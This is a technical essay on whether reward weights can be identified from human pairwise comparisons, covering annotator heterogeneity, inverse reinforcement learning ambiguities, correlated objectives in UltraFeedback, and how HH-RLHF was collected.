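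Suppose half the annotators pick response A over response B 88.1% of the time, and the other half do so 11.9% of the time. Two annotators chosen at random disagree 50% of the time, but one annotator asked twice gives different answers only 21% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that this gap, here 29 percentage points, is half the variance of people's lasting preferences, on a scale where always picking A is +1 and always picking B is −1. The proof requires an annotator's two answers to be independent given their preferences. If annotators repeat their first answer from memory, the gap will overstate how much their lasting preferences differ.

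A "no preference" button reveals the third explanation directly. The three explanations call for different remedies, which are to collect more votes and average them, to build models for different users, or to ask a better question. Lasting disagreement over a pair does not by itself show that people's weights differ, since they may have scored the responses differently. In *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, Liang (2016) makes progress on the related problem of telling error from multiple preferences by assuming that there are only a few preferences.

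### What a single set of weights means for a mixed group

Many developers fit one reward model to everyone's choices anyway. The ICML position paper *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) argues that this hides conflicts between groups, and that no amount of aggregate pairwise data can reveal them. In one simulation, two groups had opposing preferences over five attributes, and the fitted weights were close to zero. These weights predicted the combined choices well, with a mean squared error of 0.008, but the error within each group was 0.06 to 0.07. In another simulation, the ratio of within-group to overall error rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the groups moved further apart.

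The argument about identification is correct for exact opposites. The simulation by itself shows only that one set of weights describes two groups badly. One set would also describe Ana and Carla badly, but a model with two sets could find both from pairwise choices. The paper asks researchers to publish the make-up of their groups, results within each group, the size of the identification gap, and how much the conclusions depend on assumptions about the mixture. Reporting that dependence would be especially useful because it would show readers when the weights can be identified only by assuming something like "everybody likes accuracy". The same questions arise when one annotator's weights change from pair to pair because attention wanders or the prompt changes the objective.

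The fitted weights also need not equal the average of people's weights. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO follows the Borda count, which ranks responses by how often they win against the alternatives. Suppose 70% of annotators put a weight of 1 on brevity and 30% put a weight of −4 on it. The average weight is −0.5, yet a response that is one unit briefer wins 51.7% of the time. The minority's stronger preference has limited effect because a person can do no more than pick the longer response every time.

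The paper adds that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences when rewards may take any form. If rewards are weighted sums of the objectives, one can in principle learn the average from pairs of nearly identical responses. When two responses differ in brevity by 0.1 units, the briefer one wins 48.8% of the time, which correctly indicates that the average weight on brevity is negative. But annotators with large weights have more influence on that average, and one cannot tell from their choices whether they care more or are just more consistent.

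## Comparisons of behaviour in reinforcement learning

In the comparisons discussed so far, people have judged finished responses. AI systems also act in steps. For example, a coding agent may write a program, test it and release it, and each step changes what it can do next. Reinforcement learning attaches a reward to every step. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers infer the reward function from behaviour. They can use demonstrations, in which a person does the task, or comparisons, in which a person watches two attempts and says which was better. If the reward is a weighted sum of objectives, inferring it means inferring the weights.

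A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task, and a fragment is any stretch of it. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward t steps later multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Suppose an agent has written a program and can release it at once or test it first. Each step has a score for speed and one for safety. The person's true weights are 1 on speed and 3 on safety, and γ is 0.5.

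| Step | Speed | Safety | Reward with weights (1, 3) | Reward with weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Test | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Release after testing | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With the true weights, releasing at once has a return of 3 and testing first has a return of 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. For someone who cares only about safety, the returns are 0 and 1. In both cases, the return from testing first is higher by 1.

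The two reward functions differ by potential shaping. Shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s, with zero for states that end the task, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory, each addition cancels part of the next until only −Φ of the starting state remains, so all trajectories from the same start gain or lose the same amount. Setting Φ to 3 at the start and 2 after testing turns the rewards 3, 3 and 2 into 0, 1 and 0.

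### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward would leave unlimited evidence unchanged. They assume that the model describes the person's behaviour correctly and that the noise level is known. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in every state. The last column of the table shows what the evidence implies about the weights in the release task.

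| Evidence | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect | Weights that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that uses all the best actions and no others | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Safety more than twice speed |
| Noisy policy that favours better actions | Potential shaping, and shifting reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average | Safety = 2 × speed + 1 |
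| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and changes to steps that cannot be reached | Safety = 2 × speed + 1 |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Changes to impossible steps | Exactly 1 and 3 |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least those for noisy whole trajectories, plus multiplying all rewards by a positive number | Safety more than twice speed |
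| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Always changes to impossible steps and multiplication by a positive number; in some tasks, also changes that preserve the order of the rewards and which of them are zero | Ratio of 1 to 3 |

The equation in the second and third rows comes from the difference in return between the trajectories with and without testing, which is the safety weight minus twice the speed weight. A noisy annotator picks the trajectory with testing 73.1% of the time, so the difference is 1. Speed and safety weights of (0, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 5) all fit. Noisy demonstrators who start the task themselves also test first 73.1% of the time, so their demonstrations don't narrow down the weights any further.

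Fragments help because the annotator can judge a single step. Releasing at once and testing are each worth 3 with the true weights, so the annotator prefers each half the time. With weights of (0, 1), the annotator would prefer releasing at once only 26.9% of the time. Together with the earlier equation, this comparison determines both weights. As with the additive model, the inference relies on the logistic curve.

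Without noise, the same comparison is a tie, which again gives only the ratio of the weights. Noiseless comparisons also reveal less about rewards that need not be weighted sums of speed and safety. For example, rewards of 5, 5 and 1 for the three steps would rank all the fragments in the same order as rewards of 3, 3 and 2, although neither set is a multiple of the other.

The result for whole trajectories covers comparisons between trajectories with different starting states, so Φ must be the same at all starting states. If the starting state is a chatbot prompt and annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, Φ can differ between prompts, like the prompt-only part of the score described earlier.

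### When the ambiguity does no harm

A developer who only wants this program released well doesn't need to know whether the weights are (0, 1) or (1, 3), since testing first is best under both. More generally, Skalse and colleagues treat an ambiguity as harmless for a given use if all rewards that fit the evidence lead to the same result in that use. Most of the sources of evidence they study leave only harmless ambiguity for finding the best policy in the environment where people gave the evidence. Noiseless comparisons can leave ambiguity that affects which policy is chosen when actions have uncertain outcomes.

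The ambiguity can matter when the agent gains a new option. Suppose a new tool releases the program in one step, with a speed score of 5 and a safety score of 0. Under the weights (1, 3), using the tool is worth 5, more than the 4 for testing first. Under the weights (0, 1), it is worth 0, less than the 1 for testing first. Even without the new tool, an auditor could not tell from the evidence whether the person cares about speed at all.

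Two reward functions that fit the same demonstrations can also call for different actions when the odds change. Suppose releasing at once crashes the program half the time, and its average reward is 3. Demonstrations can't show whether the reward is 3 either way, or 13 after a success and −7 after a crash. If better hardware cuts the crash rate to 10%, an immediate release is still worth 3 under the first reward function, so the agent should test, but it is worth 11 under the second, so the agent should release at once.

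Skalse and colleagues prove that when the probabilities of an action's outcomes change in a new environment, the old demonstrations do not constrain the action's average reward there. For any value, some reward function fits the demonstrations and gives the action that average reward. The proof requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action. Comparisons of trajectories have an advantage here because annotators see whether the program crashed and can compare a success with a crash directly.

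Combining two sources of feedback reduces the ambiguity if each rules out possibilities that the other leaves open. But in a fixed environment, most sources leave similar possibilities open, so varying the tasks may help more than adding another form of feedback. For example, a second project in which testing slows the work by a different amount would give a second equation for the two weights.

### Partial return and regret

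Researchers often show people two short fragments of behaviour of equal length and assume that people prefer the one with the larger partial return, the sum of rewards inside the fragment. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that this assumption can fail to identify a reward in three cases. In the paper, a reward counts as identified if unlimited preferences lead to a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, which is less demanding than recovering the weights.

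In the first case, preferences are noiseless, but they can still fail to identify the better action. For example, a safe action gives 0, while a risky action has equal chances of a win and a loss of 10. Whether the win is worth 11 or 9, people prefer it to the safe result and prefer the safe result to the loss. But the risky action is worth 0.5 on average if the win is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so it is better than the safe action only with the larger win. The same problem can occur without chance. If leaving a task immediately gives a reward of −10, a two-step detour is better than leaving when each step gives −4 and worse when each step gives −6. A person who compares single steps would prefer a step of the detour to leaving in both cases.

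In the second case, attempts can end after different numbers of steps. Adding the same constant to every step's reward changes two fragments of equal length by the same amount, so no preference changes, with or without noise. But it can reverse the task. For example, adding 2 points to a reward of −1 per step can make an agent avoid the goal instead of hurrying to it. This does not contradict the result of Skalse and colleagues for noisy fragments, because they allow comparisons between fragments of different lengths, which reveal the constant. Many researchers avoid the problem by making every attempt last the same number of steps.

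The third case is comparisons of one-step fragments when the discount factor γ is unknown. These comparisons never involve a later reward, so they can't show how much later rewards count. With weights of (2, 5) in the release task, releasing at once is worth 6 and testing first is worth 5 + 4γ, so testing is better only if γ is above 0.25.

The alternative is to assume that people judge decisions by their regret. The regret of a step is the best expected return available before the action minus the best expected return still available after it. A fragment's regret is the sum over its steps, and the log-odds of preferring one fragment to another are the other's regret minus its own. For example, a car speeding toward a wall has lost no points yet, so its partial return is higher than that of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. But the second car has lower regret if it took the best actions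 available, and most people would probably prefer it.

Preferences based on regret always identify the optimal policies, even without noise, but they do not always identify the weights. Only fragments made up entirely of optimal actions have zero regret, so these fragments rank first and show which actions are best in each state. In the release task, releasing at once has a regret of 1 under weights of both (1, 3) and (0, 1), and the other steps have no regret under either. Regret therefore leaves the same ambiguity in the weights as comparisons of whole trajectories, while comparisons of single steps by partial return would identify both weights.

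The paper also tested the models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who compared fragments of a delivery task on a grid. The regret model predicted their preferences better than the partial return model and led to better policies. But it assumes that people can recognise the best action, which is doubtful when they know less about a task than the agent does. The two models make identical predictions for complete attempts that start from the same point and involve no chance events. The choice of model therefore matters more for fragments of an agent's work than for whole chatbot answers to one prompt.

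### When people don't follow the model

A researcher who assumes the wrong model of behaviour can infer the wrong weights, even when the data would identify the weights if that model were correct. Suppose the person with weights (1, 3) is short-sighted and ignores the reward for releasing after a test. Both options then look worth 3 to that person, who tests half the time. A researcher who assumes γ = 0.5 concludes that the safety weight is exactly twice the speed weight, when the true ratio is three.

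*Human irrationality* (2021) argues that wrongly assuming rationality can be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping one's initial guess, but that correctly modelled biases provide extra information. The short-sighted person's choices show that the safety weight is three times the speed weight. The choices of a far-sighted person with the same weights show that the safety weight is twice the speed weight plus 1. Both weights can be determined from these two facts together, but not from either one alone.

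In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how far behaviour can depart from a model before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. They regard some departure as unavoidable, since a complete model of how people turn preferences into actions would require solving much of psychology. They discuss earlier work that models particular departures, such as people's tendency to discount the near future too steeply or to avoid risk. A researcher may also be wrong about what the person could have done. For example, a researcher who doesn't know that the test server was down will read an untested release as a sign of indifference to safety.

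Leaving out an objective also causes errors that more data cannot correct. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) simulated a worker who cares about wages and amenities such as flexibility, with a weight of 0.6 on the logarithm of the wage and 0.4 on amenities. The data were choices between pairs of 15-period careers, and many involved a trade-off because high wages tended to come with poor amenities. A model with the correct formula reached 99.9% of the best achievable value with 25 comparisons, and in one run with 5,000 it estimated the wage weight at 0.597. A model that treated all jobs as having average amenities stayed at 91% however many comparisons it received.

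The result shows that the weights can be estimated accurately when the assumptions hold. The simulated worker followed the logistic model, and only one number had to be estimated because the weights had to add up to one.

### Goals and errors

All these results depend on knowing how a person's goals lead to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what can be inferred about the goals without that knowledge. They represent the person as a reward and a planner that turns the reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. Even someone who knows the policy perfectly sees only what the planner and the reward produce together.

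If we assume nothing about the planner that turns a reward into a policy, every reward is compatible with every policy, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that policy anyway. Acting without knowing the reward is risky because, for any policy an AI system adopts, there is a possible reward under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

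Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour doesn't favour the sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward (what the person wants) and the planner (how she turns what she wants into choices). Suppose an annotator usually picks accurate responses. The sensible explanation is that she wants accuracy and pursues it imperfectly. But she may also want nothing and pick by fixed habit, want only to make the very picks she makes, or want inaccurate responses and always choose the opposite of what she wants.

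Their argument has two parts. First, any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can be reversed together. If p(R) is the policy that planner p produces from reward R, the opposite planner −p is defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Giving −p the reward −R produces p(R), the original policy. The reversed description is only slightly longer, since it adds two minus signs, but its reward represents the opposite goal.

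Second, running a planner on its reward produces the policy, so any description of the two can be turned into a description of the policy. A short further instruction turns the policy into the fixed-habit explanation, which is therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a realistic account to be longer, because it must specify every bias in detail. For example, it would have to include the fact that irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine.

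The second part includes a conjecture that may be wrong, because the shortest description of human behaviour may be one that computes it from people's actual goals and biases. The realistic account would then be about as short as the fixed-habit one, but no shorter, and the reversed explanation would still be just as simple.

Another objection is that the argument proves too much, since one could also divide the history of the universe between laws and initial conditions in absurd ways. An odd division often does no harm when the aim is only to predict, but it matters to a developer who trains a system on the inferred reward, because two explanations that predict the same behaviour may recommend opposite actions.

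Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. They conclude that people share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone, and that AI systems will need some of these too. The additive model includes one such assumption, that people are more likely than not to pick the response they value more. This rules out the reversed explanation but doesn't settle subtler questions, such as whether an annotator who picks a long answer values length or has missed its errors.

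Learning about the planner separately also helps, because a known planner rules out the wholesale exchange of goals for errors. It doesn't identify the preferences in general, since even a perfectly rational planner leaves the ambiguities in the table above. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) therefore goes too far in holding that they can be deduced from the planner and the policy. Shah and co-authors tried to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps, but Skalse and Abate report that the attempt ran into significant practical difficulties.

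### Letting people say "equal" or "incomparable"

A "no preference" button alone cannot separate pairs that people find equal from pairs in serious conflict. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, therefore let people give four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. Their multi-objective Bradley–Terry model gives each option a separate value on every objective. Let δ be the list of differences in value between two options, and d the number of objectives. The four answers receive these scores:

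- first better: half the sum of the differences
- second better: minus half the sum
- equal: a constant α
- incomparable: κ√d times the standard deviation of the differences, plus a constant β

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. The standard deviation is large when the objectives disagree, and κ controls how strongly people react to that disagreement. The table uses two objectives, with α = 0.5, β = 0 and κ = 0.57.

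| Differences on the two objectives | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 88% | 0.2% | 7% | 4% |
| (0, 0) | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| (3, −3) | 7% | 7% | 11% | 75% |

Unlimited data would identify α, β and the sum of the objectives' values for every trajectory. If that sum is a weighted sum of known attributes, the data would also identify each attribute's total weight. If there is only one objective, nothing else remains to be identified. With two, the data do not show which objective is which. They also do not show how far apart the objectives are, because a smaller κ can compensate for a larger conflict. With three or more, infinitely many rotations of the objectives also fit the data, so the separate objectives could not be identified even if κ were known.

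In the release task, suppose the first objective is 1 × speed and the second is 3 × safety. Halving the conflict between them and doubling κ gives a first objective of 0.75 × speed + 0.75 × safety and a second of 0.25 × speed + 2.25 × safety. Every answer has the same probability as before, and the total weights on speed and safety are still 1 and 3, but the first objective now weights speed and safety equally. A researcher can avoid this by assuming from the start that each attribute serves only one objective, but then the total weights already give the weights on each objective.

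These results assume that the researcher knows the number of objectives and the attributes, and that each objective is a weighted sum of those attributes. The pairs being compared must also be more varied than for the additive model. With k attributes, there must be at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct difference vectors, so ten attributes need 55 instead of 10. The products of the vectors' entries must vary enough to separate all the pairs of attributes. Two of the vectors must also lie along the same line but differ in length, to separate a general tendency to answer "incomparable" from a reaction to conflict.

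The most important assumption is that people answer "incomparable" because the objectives conflict. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that people may also give this answer because the question is ambiguous or they lack information, but they don't model those cases. Their formula can also mistake uneven agreement for conflict. If an option is better by 10 on one objective and by 1 on another, both objectives favour it, but the differences have a large standard deviation. They show that a clear preference can be made the more likely answer whenever all objectives agree, but only with two or three objectives.

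Fitting the model is harder than ordinary logistic regression because incomparable answers can create several local optima. The bound on the error at such an optimum includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable answers and does not shrink with more data. For two objectives, a procedure exists that finds the best overall fit. For any number of objectives, the policy that maximises their sum remains identifiable, so a developer who only wants to maximise that sum does not need to identify the individual objectives.

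## UltraFeedback: two correlated objectives

Weights are hard to estimate when two objectives tend to rise and fall together, as they do in UltraFeedback, a public dataset for training reward models. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built the dataset from 63,967 instructions and had four language models from a pool of 17 respond to each. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To train a reward model, the researchers averaged the four scores, weighting them equally.

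Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, report a correlation of 0.63 between truthfulness and instruction-following across the whole dataset. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which documents a family of open language models, reports correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 among the four aspects in a newer version of the dataset with 60,829 prompts, 30 models and a different AI judge. Some of this correlation arises because a hard prompt or a weak model lowers all four scores. With both effects removed, the correlations still ranged from 0.64 to 0.75, and the lowest was between truthfulness and instruction-following.

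Subtracting one response's score from the other's cancels the effect of a hard prompt but not the effect of a weak model, so pairing strong models with weak ones makes the attribute differences more correlated.

### An experiment with known weights

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the scores to create artificial preferences with known weights, one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on instruction-following. The response with the higher weighted sum always won, and they broke ties at random. They drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs each. Across the pairs in a set, the difference between the two responses in truthfulness had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 with their difference in instruction-following. They trained reward models on each set, using the choices and a numerical summary of each text produced by the language model Llama-3-8B, but not the scores.

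They then tested the reward models on two kinds of new pairs. The familiar pairs had the same correlation as the training pairs. The shifted pairs were all conflict pairs, which gave them a correlation of −0.8.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on familiar pairs | Accuracy on shifted pairs | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 8.1 |
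| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 9.8 |

When the correlation between the training attributes rose from 0 to 0.9, the reward models did 1.7 points worse on familiar pairs and 6.7 points worse on shifted pairs. They already did 4.8 points worse on shifted pairs than on familiar ones when the attributes were uncorrelated, so about half of the gap at 0.9 is not due to correlation. Conflict pairs are probably harder anyway, because each response is better on one of the two attributes, which brings their weighted sums closer together.

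### Why accuracy on familiar data hides the problem

When one response is better on both attributes, every set of positive weights favours it. If choices are noiseless, wrong weights can therefore be detected only from conflict pairs, where each response is better on one attribute. These pairs become rarer as the correlation between the attributes rises. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that if the attribute differences follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of conflict pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

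Under the same assumption, we can calculate how well a model with badly wrong weights would do. Suppose the model has the correct scores for both objectives but reverses the weights, putting three quarters on truthfulness and one quarter on instruction-following.

| Correlation | Share of conflict pairs | Choices that the reversed weights predict correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 78% |
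| 0.6 | 30% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 93% |

At a correlation of 0.9, the reversed weights look excellent on familiar data, yet they are wrong on about half of the conflict pairs.

*Apertus 1.5* gives an example of two scores that look similar on average but differ on harder pairs. Its developers wanted to replace the four aspects with one, so they compared AI judges that scored responses on a single aspect. On RM-Bench, a test of such judges, average accuracy was 79.3% for helpfulness and 81.6% for truthfulness. On the hard pairs, which test whether a judge puts substance before style, accuracy was 67.9% for helpfulness and 80.4% for truthfulness. The developers concluded that using one aspect was a safe simplification and chose helpfulness, partly because truthfulness was the least correlated with the other three. That choice may be reasonable for building a simpler judge, but it would be a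 poor one for anyone trying to learn how much truthfulness counts.

### How correlation inflates the variance

The information matrix shows how much precision correlation costs. Suppose two attribute differences each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is r. Suppose also that p(1 − p), the variance of a single choice, is about the same number q for every pair. With n comparisons, and with a semicolon separating the rows of each matrix, the information matrix and its inverse are

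I = nq [1, r; r, 1]

I⁻¹ = 1/(nq(1 − r²)) × [1, −r; −r, 1]

The diagonal of the inverse gives the variance of each estimated weight, which is 1/(nq) multiplied by 1/(1 − r²). Without correlation the variance would be 1/(nq), so 1/(1 − r²) is the variance inflation factor. It is about 1.7 at a correlation of 0.63 and 5.3 at 0.9. A researcher must multiply the number of comparisons by this factor to estimate each weight as precisely as with uncorrelated attributes.

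With more than two attributes, r² becomes the share of the variation in one attribute difference that the other differences together explain. The correlations in *Apertus 1.5* imply factors of 2.5 to 2.9 for a model that includes all four aspects.

The variance of the estimated sum of the two weights is 2/(nq(1 + r)), while the variance of the estimated difference between them is 2/(nq(1 − r)). At a correlation of 0.9, the second is 19 times the first. The data can therefore be used to estimate the combined weight fairly precisely, which is enough to predict most familiar choices, but the estimate of how that weight is split between the two objectives is much less precise.

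Variance inflation alone seems too small to explain the experiment's results. With 15,000 comparisons, a correlation of 0.9 and choices close to even, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.04 for each weight, so an additive model with access to the scores should have estimated the weights accurately. The reward models also had to infer truthfulness and instruction-following from the text, and highly correlated training data contain few examples in which the two differ.

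Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the decline to weights that are unstable when the two objectives conflict in few pairs. This is plausible, but the experiment measures prediction accuracy under a shift in the data and does not estimate the weights. A neural network that takes a numerical summary of the text as input has no single number that represents the weight on truthfulness, so an accuracy of 57.8% can't be converted into an error in the weights.

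### Overlap and perfect correlation

The variance inflation factor reaches 50 at a correlation of 0.99 and 500 at 0.999. If the additive model is correct, enough comparisons of the same kind will still reveal both weights unless the correlation is exactly 1, as it was in the earlier example where accuracy and brevity always rose together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar likewise describe their result as a statistical difficulty rather than a failure of identification, and regard perfect correlation as unrealistic.

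Correlated objectives make it harder to satisfy overlap, the condition that the data contain all the combinations of attributes needed to tell their effects apart. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example that complete answers usually need some elaboration, so few are also succinct. Overlap can also fail between prompts and responses, for instance if questions about work nearly always get formal replies. In another experiment, on helpfulness and harmlessness, it fails between the annotators' objectives and the prompts they write.

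How much overlap a dataset needs depends on the model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require every combination of attributes to have some chance of appearing, which is sufficient even if the score can take any form. The additive model needs only enough variety to meet the rank condition. But if the ideal length differs between summaries and stories, a researcher needs examples of both at many lengths. With only short summaries and long stories, the researcher can't tell whether people would dislike a short story.

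### When an attribute is missing from the model

Leaving out one of two correlated attributes makes the estimate of the other's weight more precise, but can also make that estimate wrong. Suppose an annotator puts a weight of 1 on instruction-following and 2 on truthfulness, and the researcher measures only instruction-following. In every pair, one response is one unit better at following instructions. In 80% of pairs, that response is also one unit more truthful, and in the other 20%, the two are equally truthful.

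The response wins 95.3% of the time when it is better on both objectives (log-odds of 3) and 73.1% of the time when it is better only at following instructions (log-odds of 1). Overall it wins 90.8% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.3. The researcher therefore reports a weight of 2.3 on instruction-following, but the true weight is 1 and the other 1.3 comes from truthfulness. This is omitted-variable bias, and more data of the same kind makes the researcher more confident in 2.3 without moving the estimate closer to 1.

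The error becomes visible when the correlation changes. If a new model follows instructions one unit better but is one unit less truthful, the researcher still predicts that its responses will win 90.8% of the time, when they will win 26.9%.

In ordinary linear regression, a missing attribute causes this bias only if it affects the outcome and is correlated with a measured attribute. In logistic regression, even an uncorrelated missing attribute acts as extra noise and shrinks the fitted weights on the measured attributes. For example, if the response that follows instructions better is equally likely to be one unit more or one unit less truthful, it wins 61.1% of the time, and the fitted weight is 0.45 instead of the true 1.

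Researchers who use preference data have many chances to make this mistake. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 29,347 responses that 1,396 people rated for PRISM. The participants had first said how much seven attributes, such as factuality and safety, mattered to them. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey didn't ask about, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures designed to match the seven attributes. An analysis limited to the surveyed attributes would attribute some of the effect of length to any of those attributes that increase with length.

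Adding every attribute one can think of is only a partial solution. Each attribute that is correlated with the others inflates the variance of their estimated weights, even if annotators don't care about it. The researcher also has to know what to measure, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that nobody can list all the properties that affect people's choices. They add that a model meant to discover these properties in the text may instead learn one that only occurs alongside them.

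### Predicting choices and recovering weights

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* treats prediction and recovery as separate goals. Prediction means identifying which response has the higher weighted sum in new pairs from the same source, and recovery means estimating weights close to the true ones. The paper assumes the weights are non-negative and add up to one.

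If people choose without noise, a learner can learn to predict their choices for any mix of pairs, and the number of comparisons required grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes. But recovering the weights can be impossible. The proof uses a dataset in which one response in every pair is better on every attribute. That response always wins, so a learner can predict every choice perfectly without being able to determine whether the weights are (1, 0) or (0, 1).

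Noise changes both results. If the logistic curve is known, the win rates in such pairs give information about the weights, as the example with differences of (1, 1) and (2, 1) showed. But predicting which response is truly better becomes harder, because the choices are nearly random if almost all the pairs are close to ties. The paper restores efficient prediction by assuming that the pairs are spread out enough for near-ties to be uncommon.

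Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show which errors shrink as logistic data accumulate. Their guarantee measures the error in the weights by how much it matters for the pairs in the dataset. For two standardised attributes with errors e₁ and e₂ in their weights, the squared error in this sense is

(1 + r)/2 × (e₁ + e₂)² + (1 − r)/2 × (e₁ − e₂)²

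At a correlation of 0.9, an error in the sum of the weights counts 19 times as much as an equal error in their difference. At a correlation of 1, the difference term disappears, so the guarantee holds even if the division between the two weights is completely wrong. A guarantee about the weights themselves requires attribute differences to vary by at least some minimum amount in every direction.

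Poorly covered directions matter when a developer uses the fitted reward to choose responses. Zhu and colleagues show that, for any number of comparisons, there is a case where choosing the response with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 units of true reward on average. They recommend pessimism, or lowering the estimated reward of responses that the data cover poorly. This protects the developer from relying on badly estimated weights, but it doesn't improve the estimates.

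Real differences in people's weights can also have little effect on how accurately a model predicts their choices. Chen and colleagues found that people differed consistently in how much weight they gave to length. Yet adding personal information to a model improved its accuracy on new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone together improved it by 1.11 points. The individual weights were poorly estimated because the median person had only six conversations, so the small gain doesn't show that the differences between people are unimportant.

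### Choosing which pairs to ask about

A researcher who can choose which pairs people annotate can reduce the correlation. In a pool of 100,000 pairs with a correlation of 0.9, about 14,000 would be conflict pairs. Combining these with equally many agreeing pairs that have differences of similar size would bring the correlation close to zero. If the additive model is correct, selecting pairs by their attributes doesn't bias the estimated weights, because it doesn't change how people choose within a given pair. But the conflict pairs in such a pool usually have small differences, so each provides limited information.

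Writing new pairs as needed removes this limit. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* proves that if choices are noiseless, a learner that can write its own pairs can always recover the weights efficiently by the repeated halving described earlier. With noise, the learner asks each question many times and follows the majority. A nearly even vote is also informative, because it means the weights must be near the point where the two responses tie.

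For the logistic curve, the number of questions stays manageable as attributes are added, but halving the permitted error takes about four times as many repetitions. The repetitions must also be independent, as with the repeated votes described earlier.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects pairs that the current model considers nearly tied, and provides a guarantee on how many labels are needed. But two almost identical responses are also nearly tied, and choosing between them reveals almost nothing about the weights. The rules based on the information matrix avoid such pairs, but they need an estimate of the choice probabilities before the choices are available. Liu and colleagues caution that these rules often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that the quality of these approximations is uncertain when the reward model is a deep network.

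In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen and colleagues found that allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts made annotation considerably more efficient. These pairs cover a wider range of attribute differences, but the part of the score that depends only on the prompt no longer cancels out.

Language models can also write pairs with the required differences. *PrefPalette* (2025) used Llama 3 405B to rewrite texts so that they differed in one chosen attribute, because natural text almost never provides such pairs. It used the pairs to train small models that measure attributes, but researchers could show similar pairs to annotators. They would first have to check that the rewriting hadn't changed other attributes, since adding a false claim may also make a text longer or more confident. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose the same kind of controlled comparison. They also propose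 asking annotators to explain their choices briefly, which could reveal attributes that nobody had thought to measure.

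## HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF: how often objectives conflict

Conflict pairs carry most of the information about a trade-off, so anyone auditing a dataset needs to know how many it contains. They are likely to be common when users make dangerous requests, because giving users what they want may cause harm. The public datasets HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful" and "harmless") and PKU-SafeRLHF both cover such requests.

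### What the annotators compared

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how HH-RLHF was collected at the AI company Anthropic. Paid workers chatted with a language model and chose between two responses at each turn. In one task, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke harmful responses, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful one. The response they didn't pick in red-teaming therefore counts as the better one.

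The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The first batch had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, and later batches were almost entirely about helpfulness. Workers also recorded how strong each preference was, and the researchers dropped the weakest. This makes workers look more consistent than they were, which inflates any weights fitted to the remaining choices. Even so, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

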